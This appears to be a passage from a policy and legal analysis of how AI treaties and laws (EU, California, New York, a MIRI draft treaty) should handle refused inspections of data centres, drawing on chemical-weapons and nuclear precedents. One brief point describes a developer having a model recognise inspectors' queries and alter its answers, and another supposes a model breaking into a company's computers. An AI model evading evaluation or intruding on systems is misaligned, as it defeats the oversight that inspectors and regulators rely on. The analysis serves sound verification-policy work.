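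Individuals have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into insider dealing. He had postponed his hearing several times and declined to answer questions when he appeared. The Court of Justice held that EU law allows countries not to punish a person for refusing to give answers that could establish his liability for an offence with penalties of a criminal nature. The court added that the right to silence does not excuse obstruction such as refusing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics.

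An AI authority can therefore fine a company for withholding its logs, but it should not punish an engineer for declining to incriminate herself. This protection limits the authority's power to question staff during an inspection. The limit probably matters less for AI than for price-fixing, because much of the best evidence about a model is in records and the model itself, which don't depend on a confession.

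### California and New York

The main American state laws on advanced AI rely much more on what companies disclose about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

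SB 53 gives officials no general right to enter a data centre or test a model, so turning them away does not violate it. A company can break the law by failing to publish or send a required document, or by lying in one. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the removals and keep the full version for five years. That keeps evidence available for a later lawsuit, even though the state cannot demand the full version under the disclosure rules.

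California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. The EU's ceiling on fines for models is 3 percent of revenue, so a company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Violations, including false statements and missing reports, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not appear to create a general power to inspect models or data centres. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal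 law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law.

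## What do proposed AI treaties say about a refused inspection?

One detailed draft of an AI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would let foreign inspectors enter a suspected site within a day, whereas state officials in California and New York have no general right to inspect an AI company's data centres. The limit of 10^24 operations in the data centre example comes from this draft. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans.

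The draft is an example for governments to work from, and no country has signed it. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the institute does not expect countries to adopt such an agreement without groundwork first. A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law.

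In both versions, a state that refuses an inspection breaks the treaty, but the refusal alone does not entitle other states to use force. Neither version contains a rule on how much a refusal counts as evidence of banned training.

### Who can block an inspection

Article X of the November 2025 draft allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Any party to the treaty can request one if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities, but an Executive Council must approve the request. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either country can block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's.

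A Council member therefore never needs to refuse an inspection, because it can stop the Council from ordering one. The rules on refusal would mostly apply to other countries. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this power because no AI agreement is likely to work without them, and they expect each to keep watching the other with its own satellites and spies. That may well be realistic, but an American official who suspected a hidden data centre in China would need China's consent to send inspectors there.

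The book version spreads the power more widely. Its Council has 15 members, of which five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten are elected. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and no member has a veto. However, no rule stops an accused member from voting. If all 15 attend, the accused could block the inspection if seven others also withheld their support. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present to take any decision, so the accused and five others could also block the inspection by not attending.

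Both versions borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority of all its members. The Council may stop only a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

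| | Chemical Weapons Convention | November 2025 draft | Book version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the inspection | Three-quarters of the Council can stop it | The United States and China must both approve it | A majority of a 15-member Council must approve it |
| Can the accused state vote? | No | Yes, if it sits on the Council | Yes, if it sits on the Council |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection | 24 hours after the agency calls for the inspection |
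| Yearly limit for each state | None | 20 inspections | 20 inspections |

The chemical weapons rule makes a refusal much easier to identify, because once the 12 hours have passed, the accused state must let the inspectors in and cannot say that the Council is still considering the request. The rule also gives the state some protection against malicious requests, since the Council can consider afterwards whether the accuser abused its right and should pay some of the costs.

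The cap of 20 inspections a year protects states from harassment, but in a state with many suspected sites, inspectors could reach the cap before visiting them all. A refused visit probably would not count toward the cap, which covers only inspections that are carried out. It would be better for the treaty to state this, as otherwise a state might claim that after 20 refusals it had no further obligations that year.

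### What inspectors could still find after a day

The largest sites could finish a banned training run before a 24-hour deadline expired. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10^24 operations would take 100,000 H100s less than three hours and 10,000 H100s a little over a day. The second figure is shorter than the three days in the earlier data centre example because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

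Inspectors would not always have to prove that a training run happened. Article V of the draft requires each state to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If inspectors find 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, they have proved a breach even if the operator has deleted every model and log. That many chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be difficult to remove in a day. During the 24 hours, officials from other countries may also watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but they could not stop someone from sending a copy of the model out through a network cable.

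This is a considerable advantage over a treaty that bans only the training run, because the chips are bulky and will still be there the next day, much as the uranium in Syria was still there years later.

At declared sites, where the chips are lawful, the inspectorate would rely less on surprise visits. Article VII requires states to accept continuous checks on how the chips are used, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. An operator who wanted to hide a training run there would have to obstruct people and equipment already in the building.

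### Keeping secrets without refusing access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for protecting secrets during inspections, called managed access. They let a state restrict what inspectors see inside a site, but not keep them out altogether. The rules are in *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the convention's verification annex.

The state first has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, which brings the total to 108. During this time the inspectors may watch the exits and take samples around the perimeter, but they may not search people leaving. That would be a serious gap in an AI treaty, because someone could carry out a model on a drive in their pocket.

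Inside, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit laboratory analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of showing them all. But it must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitutional duties on property and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. It may also take measures to protect national security, but may not use this right to hide a violation.

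A state has the right to cover one machine and offer to let an inspector look under a corner of the sheet, but it is refusing access if it covers the whole building and offers nothing else. The difference is whether the state has made a reasonable effort to answer the question that prompted the inspection, which would also be a good test of partial access in an AI treaty.

Some of the specific measures would seriously undermine AI inspections, though. The Convention expressly allows a state to cover its computers and log off its systems. That makes sense when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but in a data centre they need to inspect the computers themselves. Drafters of an AI treaty would need to replace this permission with a way of checking the computers without reading everything on them.

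Two other measures would transfer better to AI. The first limits laboratory tests to banned chemicals. Similarly, a secure computer could analyse a site's logs and report only whether any training run passed the limit. The second, random selection, would work well because a large training run leaves traces in many places. If the run used a fifth of the racks in a hall, inspectors who examined 20 racks at random would have about a 99 percent chance of examining at least one that it used.

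The MIRI draft provides much less on this point. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. At declared sites, Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners where national security is at stake. But for challenge inspections, the draft doesn't list permitted measures or require a state that withholds something to offer an alternative. A state that showed inspectors half a building could argue that it had granted access, and the draft gives the Council little guidance on whether it had.

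### A right that nobody has used

No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how well these rules would work or what would happen after a refusal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention's inspections, still has to be ready for one. Member states asked it to report any problems with its preparations, and it was still reporting to them in July 2025, in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

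Syria would have been an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. According to Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, government helicopters dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. In the subtitle, Greengarden calls requesting a challenge inspection "Uncharted Territory".

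Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), of Uppsala University in Sweden, write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not demand challenge inspections when a violator has a great power as its patron. Syria fits this explanation, since Russia was protecting its government. States may also hold back because demanding an inspection that finds nothing would be embarrassing, or because there are less confrontational ways to investigate.

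Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. Their monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. If the data looked suspicious enough, inspectors would ask to visit without waiting for a government to accuse anyone. This would also avoid the MIRI draft's biggest problem, provided that neither the United States nor China could veto the trigger.

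An automatic request would probably also make refusals a little more informative, because a state could less easily claim that it was rejecting a hostile government's accusation. But the inspectorate would have to set the trigger carefully. If it checked 1,000 data centres every week with a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sites, it would get about 520 false alarms a year. Operators would soon tire of the visits, and a refusal might reflect only their frustration with false alarms.

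The Uppsala proposal does not cover what should happen after a refusal. It draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, and its recommendations concern who should inspect and what should prompt an inspection. Automatic triggers allow an inspection to begin without an accusation, but some government or council would still have to decide how to respond if it were refused.

### From a refusal to a penalty

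Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another of breaking the agreement can ask it for an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues halved that limit because AI moves quickly. The accuser can request a challenge inspection without waiting for the answer.

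If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council. If the Council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It may also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range up to military strikes.

Refusing an inspection should count as a violation, because Article X says that the host state "must" give access within 24 hours. The article expressly classes mistreating whistleblowers and revealing their identities as violations, but not refusing inspectors. A lawyer for the accused might argue from this omission that refusal is not a violation. That argument would be weak, and adding one sentence to the article would rule it out.

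The Council's remedies suit a refusal fairly well. Taking away a site's chips reduces the danger whether or not the operator used them for a banned run. But all of the remedies are optional, and the draft gives the accused only five days to reply but sets no deadline for the Council's finding. The IAEA's Board, which also had no deadline, most recently found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not report the finding to the Security Council until September 2026. In the November version, the United States and China must also both agree to the finding, so either could protect itself or a friendly country at this stage as well.

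The draft gives the Council no guidance on whether it may infer a banned training run from the refusal. Article XI has no standard of proof, no rule on adverse inferences, and no provision for appeal to a court. The Council could find either that the state refused access or that it trained a banned model, and the same remedies would be available in both cases. A careful Council would specify which violation it had found, but the text does not require this.

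The chemical weapons rules handle refusal a little better. After a challenge inspection, the team's report goes to every member state and must assess how much access and cooperation the inspected state gave. The Council then considers whether that state broke the Convention. The inspected state must also make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. These rules put a refusal formally on the record with the other evidence, but they don't create a presumption of guilt.

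### Switching off the chips

The MIRI draft's most useful response to a refusal may be in Article VII, although that article does not mention refusals. If the treaty's technical body decides it cannot get enough assurance about how AI hardware is being used, the state must switch the hardware off. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that it stays off. The drafters may have had weak monitoring technology in mind, but a refused inspection would leave the technical body equally unsure.

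This rule resembles the IAEA Board's finding that it cannot verify a state's nuclear material, since neither requires proof of wrongdoing. Unlike that finding, the AI rule immediately stops the suspected activity. It is also less harsh on an innocent operator than a finding of guilt would be. A company with an embarrassing but lawful secret can keep its chips off until it finds an acceptable way to show what it was using them for.

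A state that has turned inspectors away may also refuse to switch anything off, so the inspectorate would need another way to check whether its data centres are running. Grid records and thermal images would help, because a large data centre uses very little power when it is off. The draft also allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that secure ways to govern chips remotely might need another two to five years of development. In the November version, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so an order to switch off American or Chinese chips might not last long.

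Baker and colleagues suggest graduated steps, in which a pause comes only after questions and investigations. This would be easier on innocent operators who are slow or disorganised, but less suitable for a site that can finish a banned run in a day, where the pause would have to come near the start. An inspectorate could combine the two approaches by pausing the largest sites before asking questions and giving smaller sites more time.

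For medium-sized training runs, the MIRI draft avoids most of these problems by requiring permission in advance. A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must first show the technical body its code and data. If the developer does not provide enough access, the body can reject the run. Because the run is unlawful without permission, the body does not have to infer anything from the developer's secrecy or work out a suitable fine. This does not help with secret sites, because their developers would not ask for permission.

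### When a refusal could lead to force

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a state take Protective Actions against another state, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The acting state must have "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at developing superintelligence in breach of Article I (the basic ban) or Articles IV to VIII (on training, chips and research). Article X, on challenge inspections, is not on the list.

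A state that refuses a challenge inspection has therefore broken the agreement, but its refusal does not give other states a right to attack it. This limit is sensible because, as the worked example showed, most operators that refuse could be innocent, and a state might otherwise bomb a data centre whose owner was only protecting trade secrets.

The limit is weaker than it looks, however. A state that expels resident inspectors from a declared data centre has broken Article VII, which is on the list. It could still argue that locking out inspectors is not an activity "aimed at" developing superintelligence. But Article II weakens this argument if there is evidence of a large training run, because it provides that unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits "shall be assumed" to have that aim. The attacker would have to show credible evidence of the training run, but not of its purpose.

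The draft leaves open the very important question of whether a refusal can supply some of that evidence, and it does not define "credible evidence." Suppose power use jumps at a data centre and its host state refuses an inspection, and that together these facts make a banned run about 50 percent likely. A government that fears human extinction might easily call that credible, but the International Court of Justice would not, because it requires fully conclusive evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

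The government that wants to attack would make this judgement itself, at least at first. Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, but states may skip those measures in an emergency. The attacker must publish its reasons and targets, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. In the November version, the Council could not criticise an American strike unless the United States agreed.

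Articles XI and XII are also in some tension. Article XI lets the Council recommend Protective Actions after finding any violation, which would include a refused inspection. The better reading is that states following the recommendation must still meet Article XII's conditions, since the recommendation is for action "under" that article. Drafters who want to keep refusals from leading straight to air strikes should say so explicitly.

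Even a clear permission in the treaty might not make a strike lawful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far that article allows a state to strike first, and the Charter prevails over other treaties if they conflict. Parties to the AI agreement could promise not to retaliate against each other, but that promise would not bind countries outside it.

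A state facing an awkward inspection might prefer to leave the treaty, as North Korea tried to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993. Article XV of the draft makes leaving slower and harder. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during that time it must surrender its large chip clusters or destroy them under supervision. If it kept them, other states would again have to decide whether its refusal to cooperate was credible evidence that it meant to build superintelligence.

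## Which design suits which kind of AI prohibition?

MIRI's draft treaty does not settle whether a refused inspection counts as evidence of a banned training run. Drafters should start from what they are prohibiting, because outsiders can see clear signs of some forbidden AI activities and almost nothing of others. Any AI treaty should probably make refusal a breach in itself. Whether it should also let judges infer a hidden breach from a refusal depends mainly on how much other evidence the judges are likely to have.

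### Five tests

The table compares a rule that treats refusal only as a breach with one that treats it only as evidence.

| Test | Refusal as a breach only | Refusal as evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A finding is possible within days | A finding usually takes months or years |
| Risk of a false finding | Low | Depends on how often innocent operators refuse |
| Incentive to open the door | Depends on the penalty | Good for innocent operators, poor for guilty ones |
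| Clarity about the violation | Clear about access, silent about the forbidden activity | Names the forbidden activity, but may be wrong |
| Danger of escalation | Lower | Higher |

Treating refusal as a separate breach is faster because the accuser has less to prove, though governments can still delay. Russia turned down the American request for a New START inspection within a day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, but Washington took almost six months to declare a breach. In 1993, the IAEA's Board acted against North Korea less than two months after the request for a special inspection. The ICJ, by contrast, ruled on Myanmar almost seven years after ordering it to preserve evidence. Courts are slower than governments in any case, but even a court would need less time to establish that a state had refused inspection than to establish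 a hidden breach.

The two rules give operators different reasons to let inspectors in. If refusal only counts as evidence of a breach, an innocent operator can avoid that inference by admitting them. A guilty operator expects inspectors to find proof, and refusing can at worst lead to the same finding, so it may as well refuse. A separate penalty for refusal gives both a reason to admit inspectors, provided it is heavy enough compared with the penalty for the underlying breach.

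Accusing a state of refusing an inspection is also less inflammatory than accusing it of secretly building dangerous AI, and the state can end the first dispute by letting inspectors in. But grave accusations do not always destroy a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia have each accused the other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and that no member has ever used its withdrawal clause. The convention has no inspectorate, so such accusations can go unresolved for decades. One of the few clear answers came when Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, admitted a violation.

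Supporters of the evidentiary route can fairly complain that a finding about access reassures people too much. After the State Department found that Russia had broken its inspection duties under New START, Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, said Washington saw no evidence of non-compliance. She presumably meant non-compliance with the limits on weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank critical of arms control, called her claim "wholly misleading" if the United States could not monitor compliance. That criticism goes too far for New START, because American intelligence could rule out a large excess of warheads, but it would be fair for an AI treaty without a register of chips. The inspectorate could answer it by announcing, alongside the finding of refusal, that it cannot verify compliance with the ban.

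The evidentiary route has a more basic attraction. States would join an AI treaty to stop dangerous training, and a finding that a state refused inspection does not tell them whether they succeeded. It also seems wrong that a state can hide the evidence and then benefit from its absence. However, in the worked example, a refusal could leave the probability of guilt below 20 percent, and a treaty that convicted on that basis would mostly convict innocent states.

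### Training above a compute limit

Treating refusal as evidence of a hidden breach suits limits on training better than most AI prohibitions, because computing power leaves physical traces. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If a state refuses an inspection, other countries can still use the sales records they already hold.

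Hidden sites also leave traces, mostly during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites could probably track the construction of an underwater data centre but that finding it afterwards would be difficult, although maintenance might give it away. A site in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and its operator could pass off the construction as mining. An inspectorate should therefore keep old satellite images, since those from two years before a refusal may be more useful than those from the day after.

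People are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and points out that builders, suppliers and accountants may also notice a secret project. A state could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little, but this would be harder with several hundred people than with ten.

These traces are much weaker for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, yet in a month it could still reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Other proposals set higher limits, including one of 10^25 and two of 10^27. The table shows how long a run would take to reach each limit if every chip worked at the speed assumed in the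 data centre example.

| Limit on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 operations | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

With a limit of 10^27, an inspectorate could argue with most sites for months before a banned run could finish. With a limit of 10^24, it would have only hours or days at any site large enough for satellites to find reliably. But the higher limit would allow much more powerful models and would become less useful over time, because developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that a treaty would have to lower its limit to keep covering dangerous models.

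The rule on refusal therefore has to stop the chips from running before anyone decides what they were being used for. Investigators can infer whether the refusal hid a breach later, after they have compared the chip sales, construction images and testimony.

### Dangerous capabilities

A treaty might instead ban any model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, however much computation went into it. Inspectors can't detect that ability by measuring electricity use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with chemical weapons inspections. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is largely enough to show a violation, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

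Inspectors could test a model through its public website, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a dishonest developer might recognise them from their questions or internet addresses and change the model's answers. Outsiders also cannot test a model that its developer uses only in-house.

Even with access, inspectors must make sure that they are testing the right model, that neither side can steal the other's secrets, and that the tests measure what they are supposed to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the tests inside a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. According to the paper, existing chips are probably not secure enough to keep out a determined government, and the science of testing is immature.

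Access matters more under a ban on certain AI abilities than under a training limit, but a refusal is weaker evidence of a breach. Inspectors may need to run tests on the model's weights, which an innocent developer has good reason to guard. A refusal also does not reveal which ability the developer might be hiding. The developer could be worried about a biological weapons test, or about an unflattering result that has nothing to do with the ban.

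A better treaty would make permission depend on the test, much as the MIRI draft does for medium-sized training runs. It could forbid developers from releasing a large model, or using it widely in-house, until inspectors have tested it. If a developer refuses the test, inspectors could require the developer to guard the model as if it were dangerous, as a precaution rather than a finding that the developer broke the ban. Waiting a year for tests would be hard on an innocent developer, so inspectors would also need a deadline.

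Occasionally there will be good evidence without a test. If a model has broken into another company's computers, the victim's records may show what it can do. A tribunal could then reasonably give some weight to the developer's refusal to let anyone examine the model.

### Banned uses

For some banned uses, investigators can get most of the evidence from the product itself. Under the EU's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, for example, they can try to make such an image with an ordinary account and photographs of a volunteer. They can record what they asked for, what the system produced, and whether the same request works again.

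The images may not prove everything the ban requires, such as that the safeguards were inadequate. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU also expects those safeguards to correct misuse that people report, and it bans the use of a system only if the user's purpose is to make such material. If a picture shows a real victim, investigators also have to establish that she did not consent, but they can ask her.

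A court could fairly safely use a refusal to fill some of these gaps. If an image generator produces nude pictures of real people on request, and its provider will not hand over its safety tests or complaint records, a court could reasonably infer that the safeguards were poor. The risk of a false finding is much smaller than in the data centre example, because the images are already evidence that something is wrong and the inference concerns only what the provider did about it. The court may also hardly need the inference, since safeguards that fail repeatedly are probably inadequate whatever the records contain.

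Child sexual abuse material is harder to investigate this way, because producing it is normally a crime even for a tester. The EU ban makes an exception where national law provides a defence, so authorities should establish in advance who may run such tests.

Other banned uses can be hidden from the public. A government agency that scores citizens might show nobody the scores, and a disinformation campaign can hide which model wrote its messages. Investigators of these uses need internal records, and should treat a refusal much as they would under a capability ban. For example, an agency could not lawfully use a scoring system until it had let an auditor examine it.

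### When a company refuses

Treaties bind states, but a company may well be the one refusing inspection. A refusal by an army or a ministry always counts as the state's own act, but international law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private companies do. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A company's refusal counts as the state's act if the company was exercising governmental powers under the law, if it was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the refusal as its own.

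A state that owns shares in an AI company is responsible for the company's refusal of inspection only if it used its influence to bring about the refusal. Outsiders may find this almost as hard to prove as a banned training run.

A state can also break its own duty by doing nothing. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ found that Iran's failure to protect the embassy was a violation in itself. The court did not treat the initial attack as an act of the Iranian state, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting on the state's behalf. Their conduct became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to continue it.

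If a company's guards turn inspectors away and the government sends nobody to help the inspectors, the government has failed in its own duty. If a minister then announces that the guards were right and that inspectors will stay locked out, the refusal becomes the state's own act.

Drafters can avoid most disputes about attribution by putting the duty to provide access on the state, as Scher and colleagues do. Under their draft, the state is in breach if inspectors do not get access within 24 hours, whether it encouraged the company's refusal, ignored it or tried to overcome it. A duty to make reasonable efforts would excuse a government that went to court to compel access and lost.

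A state generally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A country whose police need a judge's permission to enter private property would therefore have to set up a court procedure that can decide within hours. If a government cannot get past the guards, it could cut the building's power, which would at least stop a training run.

Judges should be more careful about inferring a state's guilt when the refusal comes from a company, because the company may be hiding a banned run from its own government as well as from the inspectors. As in Corfu Channel, control of the territory would not be enough to prove that the government knew about the run. A tribunal would need some other evidence of that knowledge, unless the treaty makes states answerable for every banned run on their territory.

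### What other states may do about it

Treaty law lets states respond to another state's "material breach" by suspending the treaty, and sometimes by ending it. Article 60(3)(b) of the UK Foreign Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) counts violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty as a material breach. Refusing an inspection could easily qualify, because states are unlikely to give up powerful AI if they cannot check on each other. The duty to allow inspections is therefore essential, even though it is not the treaty's main promise.

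Article 60 does not say how serious the violation must be. Read literally, it covers a one-hour delay in admitting inspectors if the access duty is essential, and lawyers disagree about whether trivial violations count. Article 60(4) preserves any rules on breach in the treaty, so drafters could write that a refusal becomes a material breach after, say, ten days or when inspectors are locked out of a second site.

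Suspension would be a dangerous remedy in an AI treaty. In a treaty with many members, a party may suspend its own obligations if another's breach radically changes every party's position, and disarmament treaties are the usual example. One state's refusal to admit inspectors could therefore give all the others a legal argument for starting the training runs the treaty is meant to prevent. The Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice but makes an exception for special urgency, which a government could plausibly claim in a race to build powerful AI.

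Countermeasures are a more limited response. A state harmed by a violation may withhold something it owes the violator to bring the violator back into compliance. It normally has to demand compliance and give notice first, though it can act faster to protect its rights in an emergency. Countermeasures may not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and should be reversible where possible.

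The United States tried to follow these rules in its dispute with Russia over New START. Wan recounts in *Nuclear arms control involving China, Russia and the United States* that when Washington found Russia in violation in January 2023, it said Russia could easily cure the violation by resuming inspections. Three weeks later, President Putin suspended the treaty instead. Russia accused the United States of a material breach of its own, partly over how the Americans had converted submarine launch tubes and bombers that they no longer counted. The United States replied that the suspension was invalid, and there was no court to decide who was right.

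The US countermeasures largely consisted of stopping what Russia had already stopped. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four: withholding twice-yearly data, withholding notices of missile locations, revoking Russian inspectors' visas, and no longer sending technical data from missile tests. The United States notified Russia in advance and kept to the treaty's limits on weapons.

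An AI treaty could make the same distinction. If one state refuses inspections, its rival could turn away that state's inspectors but would still have to obey the training limit. This response would probably be lawful, but it would leave both sides knowing less. It also might not put much pressure on the first state. Russia had not asked to inspect an American site since February 2020, so it lost little when the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

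New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, warned that losing the data exchanges and the commission for resolving disputes would encourage worst-case planning. The quarrel over inspections was probably not the main cause of the breakdown, since Russia insisted that it could not separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. Still, the case suggests that a modest and well-documented charge does not prevent escalation when the two governments are already in conflict.

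Countermeasures can differ in kind from the violation. Other states could stop selling chips to a country that refuses inspection, which would put more pressure on it and slow any secret training. But countermeasures must be proportionate. In a treaty dispute over dams on the Danube, Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's breach by diverting most of the river onto its own territory. The ICJ ruled in 1997 that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Cutting off a whole country's chips because one company delayed inspectors for a day would probably be disproportionate too. Stopping deliveries to that company would be easier to defend.

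A finding that a state carried out a banned training run would justify stronger countermeasures than a finding that it refused an inspection, which makes it more dangerous to falsely infer a run from a refusal. A government that takes countermeasures against a violation that never happened has itself broken the law.

### The locked gate under three rules

If refusal is only a separate breach, the inspectorate in the data centre example can announce a violation as soon as the deadline passes, without risk of accusing a Bitcoin miner of banned training. But the penalty does not shut down the site's 10,000 H100s, so the operator could finish a training run and move the model elsewhere before the state let inspectors in.

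If refusing inspection counts only as evidence of a hidden breach, the inspectorate would probably lose its case if it had only a power reading and a refusal. Even with better evidence, it could not stop the operator from training during the proceedings.

A staged rule first treats a refusal as grounds for stopping the suspected activity. It may later treat the refusal as evidence of what that activity was. The times in the table are illustrative.

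| Time since the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | The inspectorate explains the consequences of refusing and orders the operator to preserve logs and power records |
| 24 hours | If inspectors are still outside, the state is in breach and the operator must switch off the chips |
| 24 to 96 hours | The state can reduce its penalty by admitting inspectors and handing over the records |
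| After 96 hours | The full penalty applies, and a tribunal may infer a banned run if independent indicators support it |

In the first 24 hours after the request, the 10,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a third of the limit. A run that began when the request arrived would therefore be stopped well below the limit, but one that began two days earlier would reach it shortly before the order to switch off. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in seven hours, so the largest sites would have to switch off as soon as they received a request.

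The rule is fairly tolerable for an innocent state, which would face a pause but not a charge of banned training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, switching off 10,000 of them would cost the operator $480,000 a day, or about $3.4 million a week. The treaty could compensate operators that let inspectors in on time and turn out to be innocent. It should not compensate those that refused, because that would give operators less reason to admit inspectors.

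The independent indicators must come from sources other than the refusal. Chip sales, construction images and a witness would count, but not missing logs or an uncooperative guard, which are part of the refusal. Two satellite images of the same hot roof should count as one indicator. The evidence should be strong enough to call for an explanation before anyone considers the refusal, much as in the *Murray* case.

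If the tribunal infers a banned run, it should publish which facts it relied on and how much the refusal affected the result. The state should be able to clear itself afterwards by admitting inspectors or by letting a trusted expert examine the records in private.

### Where the staged rule fails

The staged rule would do nothing at American or Chinese sites if both countries could veto an inspection, as they can in MIRI's November 2025 draft, because the 24 hours begin only after a valid request. This is a large gap, since the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power. Drafters could narrow it by allowing a veto over penalties but not over the request or the finding of refusal. Other members could then use the formal finding to support their own countermeasures. But a great power might refuse to join a treaty on those terms.

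A state may also ignore the order to switch off. Grid records or thermal images might reveal this second violation at a large site, but they would not stop it. Before any dispute arises, an inspectorate that wants a reliable pause has to attach devices that can disable the chips.

Switching off one site may not stop a training run, because developers can spread the run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that states cheating on a treaty will try this, perhaps with sites of around 5,000 chips. If one of ten such sites received an inspection request, the operator could switch it off and continue at the other nine. To prevent this, the inspectorate would need the power to pause every site that might be connected to the first, which would make a false alarm much more disruptive.

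Disputes about the indicators would be just as difficult. The best evidence of a secret training run might come from an intelligence agency that will not reveal its source. The accused state could reasonably object that it cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and its rivals would have a motive to exaggerate. A judge with access to the secret material might help, but the accused state would have to trust the judge.

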